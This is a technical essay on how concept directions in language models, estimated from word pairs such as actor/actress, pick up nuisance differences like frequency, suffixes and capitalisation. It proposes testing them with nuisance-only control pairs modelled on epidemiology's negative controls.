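# Nuisance-only control pairs: testing concept directions for contamination and adjusting them

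## Concept directions and how unwanted differences enter them

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes with them. Researchers who study models' internals often look for a concept direction, a vector that represents one change of meaning, such as from male to female or from English to French. They project a model's internal state onto the direction to measure how strongly the concept is present, or add the direction to the internal state to steer the output. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

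Analysts usually estimate a concept direction from pairs of words or texts that differ in the concept. They subtract one vector from the other within each pair and average the differences. The average keeps whatever differences the pairs share, which may include more than the intended meaning. "Actress" differs from "actor" in gender, but also in its ending and in how often people write it. Any property other than the concept is a nuisance, and the part of an estimated direction that comes from nuisances is its contamination. One way to look for contamination is to use a nuisance-only control pair, which differs in a nuisance but not in the concept. Two masculine nouns of unequal frequency are an example.

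### Context vectors, word vectors and the softmax

The framework behind most of this work comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It concerns the last step of a language model, the choice of the next word. The model maps the text so far, the context x, to a context vector λ(x). It also stores one output vector, or unembedding vector, γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A formula called the softmax turns the two into probabilities:

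P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′))

Here λ(x)ᵀγ(y) is the dot product of the two vectors. The denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels when one compares two words in the same context:

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The difference vector on the right, together with the context, therefore determines how likely the model is to predict "queen" rather than "king". The formula doesn't limit the vector to differences in gender. If the model assigns "king" a higher probability partly because it is the more common word, the vector includes that effect too.

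### Counterfactual pairs and the mean difference

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor that can change in isolation. They treat each concept as binary and ordered, so male⇒female and female⇒male have opposite signs. A counterfactual pair is two outputs that differ only in the concept's value, such as "king" and "queen". In the ideal case, the difference vectors of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector, which represents the concept among the output vectors.

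Real difference vectors are only roughly parallel, so Park and colleagues estimate the direction by the mean over n pairs, which they then scale to length one:

d̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ = γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))

The same arithmetic is common in a model's middle layers, where analysts typically subtract the average activation (the internal vector at some layer) of one set of texts from that of another. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that, for equally weighted matched pairs, this difference of means equals the average of the paired differences. Averaging therefore affects nuisances in the same way in both settings, although the softmax argument applies only to the last layer.

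### Causal separability and the causal inner product

Two concepts are causally separable if each can change while the other stays fixed. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, since a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

Ideally, causally separable concepts would have perpendicular directions, but training doesn't determine the angles between output vectors. It depends on the vectors only through the probabilities. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A preserves every dot product λ(x)ᵀγ(y), and therefore every probability, but can change the angles. The mean difference avoids this problem because, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation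 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, computing it requires no inner product, whereas computing any cosine between two directions does.

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. It has the form ⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀMv for some matrix M. To find M they assume that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, its position on one concept is independent of its position on any causally separable concept: learning that a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Given enough mutually separable concepts to span the space, this assumption narrows M to a family with as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. They take the simplest member,

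M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary, and they say openly that no principle singles it out.

Using this M is equivalent to whitening the space by replacing each output vector γ with Cov(γ)^(−1/2) γ, then taking ordinary dot products. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) describes whitening as rescaling each eigenvector direction of the covariance matrix by the inverse square root of its eigenvalue. This halves components along a direction with variance 4 and doubles those along a direction with variance ¼, so the word vectors end up with equal variance in every direction.

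There is evidence that this matters in practice. In Google's Gemma-2B model, Park and colleagues found that the causal inner product captured semantic relations between concepts that ordinary angles did not. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that features learned from an unwhitened unembedding matrix had no coherent meaning. However, *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether whitening helps carry concept directions from one language to another, and found that it beat plain alignment in only 50.3 percent of comparisons across 17 models and four language pairs. A fake version with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat plain alignment in 51.0 percent, so the particular directions in the covariance matrix added nothing on that task. Whitening can also make unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular, which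 raises doubts about how to interpret a projection.

### The original experiment

Park and colleagues worked with Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which has seven billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 dimensions. They estimated directions for 27 concepts, each from a short list of pairs. Many of the pairs came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word analogies. ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for about eight of the other concepts, including the four language concepts.

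| Concept | Example pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| pronoun ⇒ possessive | he, his | 4 |
| male ⇒ female | actor, actress | 11 |
| frequent ⇒ infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| English ⇒ French | April, avril | 46 |
| singular ⇒ plural | album, albums | 63 |

One reason is that each word must be a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no output vector of its own and the pair prince/princess is excluded. Some of the remaining tokens are ambiguous. The French words "bas" and "est", for example, are also the first pieces of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary". Park and colleagues acknowledge that this ambiguity adds considerable noise that they could not remove.

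To test whether a concept's word pairs share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the rest, and projected the omitted pair's difference vector onto it. They also projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs for comparison. The omitted pairs aligned with the estimated direction much better than the random pairs did for every concept except thing⇒part ("bus" and "seats"). The directions also worked for steering once converted to the space of context vectors. Adding the male⇒female direction to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the model's top prediction and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

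The framework is now a common starting point. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the hypothesis by name up to December 2025, and they say the work of Park and colleagues is often cited as seminal. They also note that the framework's theorems cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that some features, such as a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite from which to build a pair. Researchers still use the recipe on newer models. Acharya and colleagues reused the 27 concepts, and Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, estimated 28 contrasts between languages in each of three models. Marinov and colleagues call their translation pairs a "practical proxy for ideal interventions",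 conceding that a word and its translation differ in more than language.

### A model of contamination

A simple linear model makes the consequences of such impure pairs explicit. It is a derivation from the definitions above, not a result that Park and colleagues state. Write the difference vector of pair i as

dᵢ = aᵢw + Σₖ bᵢₖnₖ + εᵢ

The vector w is the true concept direction, and aᵢ, a positive number, is the strength with which pair i expresses it. Each nₖ is the direction of one nuisance, such as frequency or a suffix. The number bᵢₖ records how far nuisance k changes in pair i, and its sign records which way. The last term, εᵢ, collects whatever is peculiar to the pair. Averaging over n pairs gives

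d̄ = āw + Σₖ b̄ₖnₖ + ε̄

where the bars denote means over the pairs. The middle term is the contamination.

How much a nuisance contaminates the concept direction depends on b̄, the mean of its coefficients over the pairs. If the second word is rarer by one unit in five of ten pairs and more common by one unit in the other five, b̄ is zero and frequency drops out. If it is rarer in eight pairs and more common in two, b̄ is 0.6, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not reduce it. A larger sample reduces only the idiosyncratic terms and the nuisances whose sign varies at random, and it reduces them slowly. Even a nuisance with no systematic tendency can therefore contaminate a direction computed from a short list. If the nuisance takes the values +1 and −1 with equal chance, the typical size of b̄ is 1/√n, which is about 0.30 for the 11 male/female pairs and 0.13 for the 63 singular/plural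 pairs.

If w and n are perpendicular unit vectors, with ā = 1 and b̄ = 0.5, the estimated direction is about 27 degrees from the true one (cosine 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89). Whitening does not correct this error because it is a linear map. The whitened average is the average of the whitened differences, so it still contains every nuisance with a non-zero mean. Even a nuisance exactly perpendicular to the concept under the causal inner product can contaminate the estimate, because nₖ can still be added to w.

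The leave-one-out check does not expose the problem either. When all the pairs share a nuisance, the omitted pair shares it too, which raises that pair's projection onto the estimated direction. Good alignment shows that the pairs have something in common, but not that it is the concept. Marinov and colleagues argue that the consistency of their results across languages and models makes it unlikely that lexical artifacts alone explain them. This is reasonable, but an artifact that recurs in every word list would also produce consistent results.

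Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated contamination of steering vectors directly by planting a nuisance. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, they sorted the example texts for ten concepts into five topics, then built a skewed data set in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one topic. The mean-based vector (the average for the target concept minus the average over all concept classes) had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. This skew is extreme and the examples were not matched pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how contaminated an ordinary word list is. Milder imbalances arise easily, however. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as things that often differ between two sets of contrasting prompts.

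### Actor and actress

The example that Park and colleagues give for male⇒female, actor/actress, contains at least two nuisances. The words differ in form, since "actress" has the suffix "-ess". They also differ in frequency, since "actor" is more common, partly because it can also refer to performers of either sex. Linguists have had trouble separating these properties in the same nouns. Sprouse et al. (2021) ask whether pairs such as actor/actress and prince/princess behave as they do in English sentences because of a grammatical asymmetry between the forms or simply because of their relative frequency.

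Frequency can contaminate a direction in the way modeled here only if it leaves a roughly linear trace in the output vectors. Several studies have found such a trace. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, projecting the output vectors onto a single bias vector in the model's final stage recovers word frequency fairly well. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports that a common direction of the output vectors encodes the logarithm of a token's average output probability. The relationship is only approximately linear, though. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that early in OLMo-1B's training, the length of the output vectors rises with token frequency but falls for the most frequent tokens.

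Park and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. In LLaMA-2, their frequent⇒infrequent direction overlapped strongly with many concepts from which it should be separable when they used the ordinary inner product, and much less when they used the causal one. Whitening may therefore reduce the apparent overlap with frequency, but it is hard to rely on this in general. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that three newer model families encode high-frequency tokens at both ends of the unembedding matrix's spectrum, where variance is largest and where it is smallest. Whitening shrinks the high-variance directions and stretches the low-variance ones.

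Capitalisation looks like another case. The example pair for English⇒French, "April" and "avril", changes language and also loses a capital letter, while the French⇒German pair, "ami" and "Freund", gains one. Park and colleagues found that the capitalisation direction had a non-trivial inner product with every language direction except French⇒Spanish, even after whitening, and suggested that differing capitalisation rules were the reason. In the model's terms, b̄ for capitalisation is nonzero in those lists.

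If a nuisance changes in every pair in the same fixed proportion to the concept, averaging or reweighting the pairs cannot separate the two. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) gives a short proof for a general case with four attributes. When the data contain only items with all four absent and items with all four present, they determine the sum of the four effects but not how it is divided among the attributes. For the same reason, a list containing only pairs like actor/actress cannot separate gender from the suffix. Adding king/queen and man/woman helps because those pairs change gender without the suffix, but they don't help separate gender from word frequency if the feminine word is rarer in them too.

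### Does the direction leave out correlated concepts?

Park and colleagues write that a direction built from counterfactual pairs "does not incorporate any information about correlated but off-target concepts", and they suggest that one might view it as an ideal linear probe. A linear probe, the usual alternative, is a classifier trained to predict the concept from context vectors. If French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to use French as a clue.

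Counterfactual pairs do keep correlations between texts out of a concept direction, which is an advantage. The difference between "queen" and "king" isn't calculated from a sample of French and English documents, so the share of French texts about men doesn't affect it. But this claim relies on defining a counterfactual pair as two words that differ only in the target concept. If the words also differ consistently in another way, that difference enters the direction, just as a correlation between texts enters a probe. For example, if the feminine word is usually the rarer one, the male⇒female direction also points partly towards rarer words.

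Requiring all difference vectors to be parallel does not prevent contamination either. Suppose the nuisance changes in fixed proportion to the concept in every pair, so that bᵢ = c·aᵢ. Then every difference vector is a positive multiple of w + cn. The formal condition for a representation holds, but the direction is still wrong by cn.

The same three researchers, now with Todd Nief, are more cautious about probes in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). They use mean differences of context vectors as probes and say that it is generally unclear what makes a probe ideal. Their main theorem on steering assumes a probe with no off-target entanglement, which they call "a stringent requirement", and they add that probes trained on finite data are not guaranteed to meet it. These remarks concern context vectors, not the word pairs of 2023, so they do not retract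 the earlier claim. For the word pairs, the condition can at least be examined one nuisance at a time, by holding gender fixed and varying frequency, suffix or capitalisation.

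## Building pairs that change only a nuisance

An analyst needs pairs that differ in frequency but not in gender, such as "king" and "duke", which are both masculine nouns, though "duke" is rarer. If the male⇒female direction represents gender alone, the difference vectors of such pairs should on average have little projection onto it. A consistent projection suggests contamination. Epidemiologists have long used this reasoning and have worked out in some detail what a good control requires.

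### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists often compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not. People who get a flu vaccine may also take better care of their health in other ways, which would make them less likely to be hospitalized even if the vaccine did nothing. A factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome is called a confounder. One way to detect it is to examine a negative control outcome, which the confounder can affect but the treatment cannot.

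*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of influenza vaccination in the elderly. Although the researchers tried to control for confounding, vaccinated people had 0.82 times the risk of hospitalisation for influenza that unvaccinated people had (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.92). They also had 0.83 times the risk of hospitalisation for injury (0.75 to 0.91). A flu vaccine does not prevent injuries, so vaccinated people probably took better care of their health in general, which lowered both risks. The vaccine may still have had an effect, because the confounder need not influence the two outcomes equally.

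A period when a treatment can have little effect can also serve as a control. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) reports on 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. Compared with unvaccinated people, vaccinated people had 0.39 times the risk of death before the influenza season, when there was little influenza to protect them from, and 0.56 times the risk during it. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses moved the estimates further from 1. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, and the diagnosis codes did not capture this difference in health.

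Shi and colleagues list three requirements for a negative control. It must be irrelevant to the effect under study, so in the vaccine example, the vaccine must not influence injuries. It must share the source of bias, since an outcome unrelated to everything would show no association whether or not the main result was biased. And the study must have enough power to detect the bias, which it may lack if the control outcome is very rare or only weakly related to the confounder. The first two requirements are causal assumptions that the data alone cannot establish, so researchers have to defend them using knowledge of the subject.

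Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, cite a review of 184 papers in which 43.5 percent did not specify the type of bias they were looking for and only 4.3 percent explained why the control should share it. They recommend stating in advance the expected direction of the bias and what will count as a null result. A Finnish vaccine study, *Spotlight influenza*, had an explicit rule that residual confounding was unlikely if the adjusted confidence interval for off-season hospitalisation included 1. A very imprecise estimate would also satisfy that rule, so the rule is useful only in a study with adequate power.

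### What carries over to word pairs

The linear model of contamination gives these requirements a precise form. The difference vector of control pair j has the same three parts as a target pair's:

cⱼ = αⱼw + Σₖ βⱼₖnₖ + ηⱼ

For a frequency control, irrelevance means αⱼ is zero. Sharing the source of bias means the coefficient on the frequency direction has the same sign as in the target pairs, and preferably a similar size. The coefficients on all other nuisances should be zero or cancel across pairs. Adequate power means that, averaged over the available pairs, the frequency term is clearly larger than the remainders ηⱼ.

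An analyst of word vectors can look for control pairs with the same frequency gap as the target pairs. As far as the linear model holds, the control pairs and the contamination then contain the same nuisance vector in the same amount. An epidemiologist cannot match the two this way, because no one can choose how strongly health-seeking behaviour influences injuries. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that a small bias in the control may accompany a substantial one in the main result.

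The analogy is weaker in other respects. Epidemiologists mostly use negative controls to detect confounders that nobody has measured, and injuries can reflect many unrecorded differences between people at once. A frequency control tests only for frequency, so a direction can pass and still be contaminated by a nuisance that nobody listed. In this way it is like a laboratory control that leaves out one known ingredient. Patients are also usually sampled from a population, whereas an analyst picks words by hand, so it is less clear what a confidence interval over word pairs means.

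It is also harder to ensure that a control pair leaves the target unchanged. We know from biology that a flu vaccine cannot prevent a fall, but sameness of meaning is a matter of degree, and even a small difference can distort the test. Suppose that the true concept direction w and the frequency direction n are perpendicular unit vectors, and that the estimated concept direction is w + 0.2n, scaled to length one. A perfect control pair with difference vector 0.2n has a control score (its projection onto the estimated direction) of about 0.04. If the pair also changes the target by a tenth of the usual amount, adding 0.1w, the score rises to about 0.14. The target change adds almost its full 0.1 to the score, while the nuisance adds only about 0.2 × 0.2 because n has a weight of just 0.2 in the estimated direction. An analyst could therefore mistake a slight shift in meaning for serious contamination.

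Errors can also hide contamination. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that opposing biases may produce a null result. If a control pair changes two nuisances, one that projects positively onto the direction and one that projects negatively, its score can be near zero even though both contaminate the direction.

### From suspected nuisances to matched pairs

No standard protocol exists for word pairs, but work on texts, the epidemiological guidance and the linear model together suggest one. The first step is to list the ways the two sides of the target pairs might differ. For male⇒female, plausible entries are frequency, suffixes, word length and the number of other meanings. For longer texts, *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) suggests length, sentiment, topic and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

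The analyst then measures how much each nuisance changes within each target pair. Frequency gaps are best expressed in logarithms, because the output vectors have been found to encode roughly the logarithm of a token's probability. If "actor" occurred 40 times per million words and "actress" 10 times (invented figures), the gap in base-10 logarithms would be −0.6. The mean gap over the list is the b̄ of the linear model, up to a choice of units. If the effect is linear, a nuisance whose mean gap is close to zero needs no control pairs.

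Sood proposes correlating the change in each nuisance with the pairs' projections onto the estimated concept subspace (a direction, in the simplest case). This needs no additional pairs, but it fails when a nuisance changes by the same amount in every pair, because a correlation with a constant is undefined. If every feminine word in the list ended in "-ess", for example, the correlation could not reveal the suffix, even though this is the case in which the suffix contaminates the average most. Sood's estimation procedure also assumes that incidental changes average out across pairs, but a systematic gap does not. The choice of which nuisances need controls should therefore be based on the mean gap.

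Next, the analyst builds control pairs whose frequency gaps are similar in size to those of the target pairs and have the same sign. For a target gap of −0.6, the analyst looks for two masculine nouns, or two feminine ones, of which the second is about a quarter as common as the first. Pairs with a gap of −1.8 would have three times the frequency component and would overstate the problem. Dividing by three would correct this only if the effect is linear over that range, which the results for OLMo-1B make doubtful. Matching the starting frequency as well is safer, so that a target pair that drops from 40 to 10 per million has a control pair that also drops from about 40 to about 10. All the control pairs should run from common to rare, or their frequency components will cancel.

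Control pairs should not reuse words from the target pairs. With 11 target pairs, one of which subtracts "actor", the mean difference vector contains −1/11 of the vector for "actor". A control pair that subtracts "actor" from a rarer masculine noun also contains that vector with a minus sign, which raises the pair's score even if frequency has no effect.

### Checking that the target stays fixed

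Judging whether a pair leaves the target unchanged is the step most open to error. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, describes the most careful published version of this step, for whole texts instead of single words. Klein examines linear scores that are supposed to measure a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and edits the texts to change only a nuisance. Two language models then judge each edit. They see the original and the edited text in random order and are not told which is which or what was supposed to change. For an edit to pass, both judges must find that the target is unchanged, that there is no other major change of meaning and that the edited text is no less fluent. The nuisance must also have changed, which Klein checks with the judges in some settings and with a word list in others.

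| Target | Nuisance | Edits judged | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment in restaurant reviews | Food sentiment | 210 | 41% |
| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Negative sentiment in product reviews | Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Negative sentiment in product reviews | First-person wording | 1,083 | 68% |

The gender edits change only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names, which may be why they did so well. The food edits did worse even though people wrote them, so human authorship does not guarantee good edits. Mechanical replacement can be even worse. In a data set of toxic comments, rule-based swaps of religious or sexual identity passed only 13 percent of the time in one direction and 29 percent in the other.

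The judges make mistakes and agree with each other only poorly to moderately. In a pilot they missed real changes in negation, so Klein switched to a word list ("not", "never" and so on) for that check. The filter may matter less for some purposes than these problems suggest, since rankings of the scores by nuisance sensitivity, computed with and without the rejected edits, correlated at 0.77 or higher. This is more reassuring for comparisons between scores than for the size of any one effect.

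Dictionaries and human raters can check that both words in a control pair have the same value of the concept, such as the same gender. Ideally, the raters don't know which nuisance is being tested. The concept direction should not be used in this check. An analyst who assumed that a large projection meant a pair's gender had changed, and discarded every such pair, would find no contamination even if it existed. Using a second gender direction from the same model is hardly better if the word pairs used to build it have the same frequency gap.

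### Held-out pairs and positive controls

The analyst can average the difference vectors of some control pairs to estimate the nuisance direction, then remove it from the concept direction. The same pairs cannot test whether the removal worked, because their mean score is exactly zero once their average vector has been projected out, even if that vector represented only the quirks of a few nouns rather than frequency.

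The experimenter therefore has to divide the control pairs into an estimation set and a held-out set before looking at their scores. The division should be by word, not just by pair, because if "king/duke" is in one set and "king/earl" in the other, the vector for "king" is in both. Klein similarly keeps all versions of a restaurant review in the same split. Sood, drawing on earlier work about texts in causal studies, warns that using the same data to learn a representation and to estimate an effect can introduce serious bias. A stricter division would use different kinds of control, such as synonyms for estimation and same-gender nouns for testing. If the adjustment succeeded on both, a side effect peculiar to synonyms could not explain the success.

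Even with well-built control pairs, a null result is ambiguous. The direction may be free of frequency, or it may be so noisy that nothing projects onto it consistently. Positive controls, in which the target changes and the nuisances are matched, help to distinguish the two cases. "Uncle" and "aunt" would be such a pair if the two words prove to be about equally common. Positive controls should have clearly positive scores, and the analyst must leave them out when estimating the direction. Klein's restaurant reviews include such a check, with edits that reverse the opinion of the service but leave the opinion of the food unchanged.

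Medical studies pair the two kinds of control for the same reason. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* used fatigue as a positive control, to check whether the method would reproduce an established consequence of infection. Its negative controls included ingrown toenails and hearing-aid fittings. It also compared people who received a flu vaccine on odd-numbered days with those who received one on even-numbered days, two groups that should not differ.

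Klein's placebo edits, a counterpart to the odd-and-even comparison, replace neutral words with synonyms and leave both target and nuisance unchanged. (Political scientists and economists use the term "placebo tests", though *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* reports no clear consensus on its definition.) For a gender direction, a placebo pair would be two masculine nouns of equal frequency. The spread of placebo scores indicates how much a score varies when neither gender nor frequency changes.

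Positive controls are also useful when a nuisance weakens the measured effect of the target. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that push an estimate towards zero, and that positive controls may detect them better. For words, the equivalent would be a nuisance that makes a gender direction respond less to gender than it should.

### Frequency: synonyms are rarely exact

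Park and colleagues' frequent⇒infrequent list consists of common and uncommon synonyms, so its pairs are candidates for frequency controls, but its example pair, "bad" and "terrible", also changes intensity. How much that matters depends on the target. The pair fails as a control for a sentiment direction because "terrible" is more negative than "bad", which changes the target itself. For male⇒female, the pair is at least neutral in gender, but a non-zero score could come from intensity instead of frequency. Removing the pair's difference vector would then remove some intensity along with some frequency.

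Klein had the same difficulty with negation. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also sharpens the opinion. When negation and sentiment were uncorrelated in the training data, removing a negation moved the scores in the opposite direction from the one expected of a nuisance effect, by 6 or 7 percent of the gap between positive and negative reviews. Klein thinks sharper opinions are a plausible explanation, even though an edit was accepted only if both judges agreed that the strength of the opinion was unchanged. Two language models that reread the accepted edits rated 12 to 22 percent of them as broken or as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact.

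Rare synonyms tend to be stronger, more formal or more specialised than common ones, so adding more pairs won't necessarily cancel these side effects. Spelling variants such as "gray" and "grey" have almost the same meaning but belong to different varieties of English. Pairs of unrelated nouns of the same gender, such as "king" and "duke", differ in many other ways, including rank, though with enough pairs these differences may average out. Because every kind of pair has side effects, an analyst can use several kinds with different side effects and report their scores separately. If synonyms, spelling variants and unrelated nouns all have similar scores, the greater intensity of rare synonyms is unlikely to be the explanation.

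Pooling the control pairs would be a mistake. Bots and colleagues caution that combining negative controls that indicate bias in different directions can give an overall estimate of no bias. They suggest ranking the controls beforehand by how well each is likely to meet the assumptions. For a gender direction, same-gender nouns might rank above "bad/terrible", because the target pairs are also nouns for people.

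### Suffixes: no exact control for "-ess"

Plural pairs such as "album" and "albums" are a poor control for the suffix in "actress", even though they are plentiful and both words have the same gender. The plural ending attaches to almost any countable noun and changes only its number, while "-ess" attaches to few nouns and makes new ones. A model could well represent the two endings along unrelated directions. A score of zero for plurals would then show that the plural ending does not contaminate the gender direction, which was hardly in doubt, but it would not test "-ess". In epidemiological terms, the control is irrelevant to the target but may not share the source of bias.

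Other noun endings come closer. "Book" and "booklet" differ by an ending that makes a new noun, although it also implies a smaller object. "Kitchen" and "kitchenette" do the same, but "-ette" is feminine in "usherette", so this pair may still carry gender. "Fort" and "fortress" differ by the same letters as the feminine ending "-ess", but one pair is too few to average.

Adding the feminine suffix "-ess" to a word always changes its gender, so the two are not causally separable and no strict nuisance-only pair can exist for the suffix. Gender can still change without the suffix, as in "king" and "queen".

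We can still vary the suffix among pairs that all change gender. "King/queen" has no suffix on either side, and in "widower/widow" going from male to female removes an ending. If a direction built from actor/actress pairs gives both kinds of pairs much lower scores than other "-ess" pairs of similar frequency, the suffix is a likely cause. These pairs are positive controls with a deliberately altered nuisance, and they test for the effect of "-ess" roughly as control pairs test for the effect of frequency.

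### Language: translation adds grammatical gender

Language is a nuisance only if it changes within the target pairs. Its gap is zero in a male⇒female list made entirely of English pairs. But it could plausibly contaminate a direction from informal to formal English, because formal words often come from French. For example, "commence", the formal counterpart of "begin", is also a form of a French verb. The natural control is an English-French translation pair in which both words are equally formal.

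Park and colleagues use "house" and "maison" as one of their English⇒French pairs. "Maison" is grammatically feminine, while "house" has no grammatical gender. This is a minor impurity when testing a formality direction, but it could be a serious one for a male⇒female direction, because a positive score might come from femininity rather than French. The control should not depend on the empirical question of whether a model represents the grammatical gender of "maison" along the same direction as the gender of a queen.

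Balancing feminine nouns like "maison" with masculine ones like "livre" ("book") helps if the two genders have equal and opposite effects. One can also translate words that have no gender. Park and colleagues' French⇒German pairs include "déjà" and "bereits", both meaning "already". Such pairs avoid gender, but adverbs are less comparable to the nouns in a typical gender list. If both languages have grammatical gender, one can choose translations that keep it, such as French "musique" and Spanish "música", which are both feminine. The words for "war" would not qualify in German and Spanish, because "Krieg" is masculine and "guerra" is feminine.

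These examples come from an experiment in which Park and colleagues took word pairs from a bilingual dictionary and kept those in which each word was the other's top translation. This filter removes many loose translations, but it doesn't match the words for grammatical gender, frequency or capitalisation.

### What single-token words rule out

The single-token rule that excluded "princess" from Park and colleagues' pairs also applies to control pairs, and it tends to exclude the words that controls need most. Tokenizers generally keep common words whole and split rare ones, so frequency controls come mostly from common words, where large frequency gaps are hard to find. An analyst may be unable to match the gap in a target pair whose second word is only just common enough to be a single token. Words with long suffixes are also likely to be split, which leaves fewer candidates for a suffix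 control.

For an ambiguous surviving token such as "est", a dictionary's count for the French word understates how often the model processes the token. Counting tokens in text split by the model's own tokenizer measures the frequency gap better, but it does not separate the token's meanings. Ambiguous tokens are therefore best left out of control pairs, even when a short target list has to include them.

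A model with a larger vocabulary eases the restriction to single-token words. Using a middle layer instead of output vectors also eases it, because the analyst can average the internal vectors over all the tokens of a word or text, as Klein does. "Princess" then becomes usable, but it has two tokens while "prince" may have one, so the number of tokens is another nuisance to match.

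## Projecting control pairs and reading the result

The test compares how far control pairs and target pairs move along the estimated direction. It takes only a few lines of code once the control pairs exist, but interpreting the result is harder because contamination isn't the only thing that can make control pairs move.

### The control score

As before, dᵢ is the difference vector of target pair i, cⱼ is that of control pair j, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the chosen inner product.

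1. Set some target pairs aside, average the difference vectors of the rest and scale the average to length one. This gives the concept direction v.
2. For each control pair, compute the control score sⱼ = ⟨v, cⱼ⟩.
3. Average the control scores to get s̄.
4. Project the target pairs set aside in step 1 onto v and average the results to get t̄.
5. Report the ratio R = s̄ / t̄.

The division makes the score interpretable, because a raw score of 3 could be large or small depending on the model, the layer and the inner product. An R of 0.1 means that changing only a word's frequency moves it a tenth as far along the gender direction as switching between the words of a typical target pair.

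Park and colleagues scaled projections in a similar way in a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They took 593 noun categories, such as "animal" and "mammal", from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For each category, they used Gemma-2B's vectors for 70 percent of the words to estimate a category vector, then projected the remaining words onto it. Their theory predicts a scaled projection of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored near 0.

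The pairs in step 4 must not be the ones used to compute v, because any set of pairs has a positive average projection onto its own mean direction, even if the pairs have nothing in common. Whitened output vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, so in LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 dimensions, the difference between two random words has an average squared length of 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. The mean of 11 such differences has a length of about √(8,192/11) ≈ 27, which is also the average projection of those 11 pairs onto their own mean direction. Eleven new random pairs would have an average projection of about zero. Reusing the old pairs would therefore inflate t̄, shrink R and make a contaminated direction look cleaner. If there are too few target pairs to split, the analyst can leave out one at a time, as Park and colleagues did.

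Matching the first words in the control list with different second words changes the individual control scores but not their mean, because the mean equals the projection of the average second word minus the average first word. In a related result, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that a measure of how parallel the differences in a list of word pairs are could stay above zero even after they reassigned the second words at random. This is to be expected, since a plural noun still differs in number from an unrelated singular noun. Random re-pairing is therefore a poor baseline for the control score, and placebo pairs, such as two masculine nouns of equal frequency, are a better one.

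### Three contributions to the score

The linear model shows what the mean control score contains. Suppose the control pairs change only frequency, by an average amount β along a unit vector f. Let L be the length of the average target difference. If we leave out the idiosyncratic terms,

s̄ = (β / L) × [ ā⟨w, f⟩ + b̄_f + Σₖ b̄ₖ⟨nₖ, f⟩ ]

where the sum covers every nuisance except frequency. The bracket adds up the true overlap between gender and frequency, the contamination by frequency, and the contamination by nuisances whose directions are correlated with frequency.

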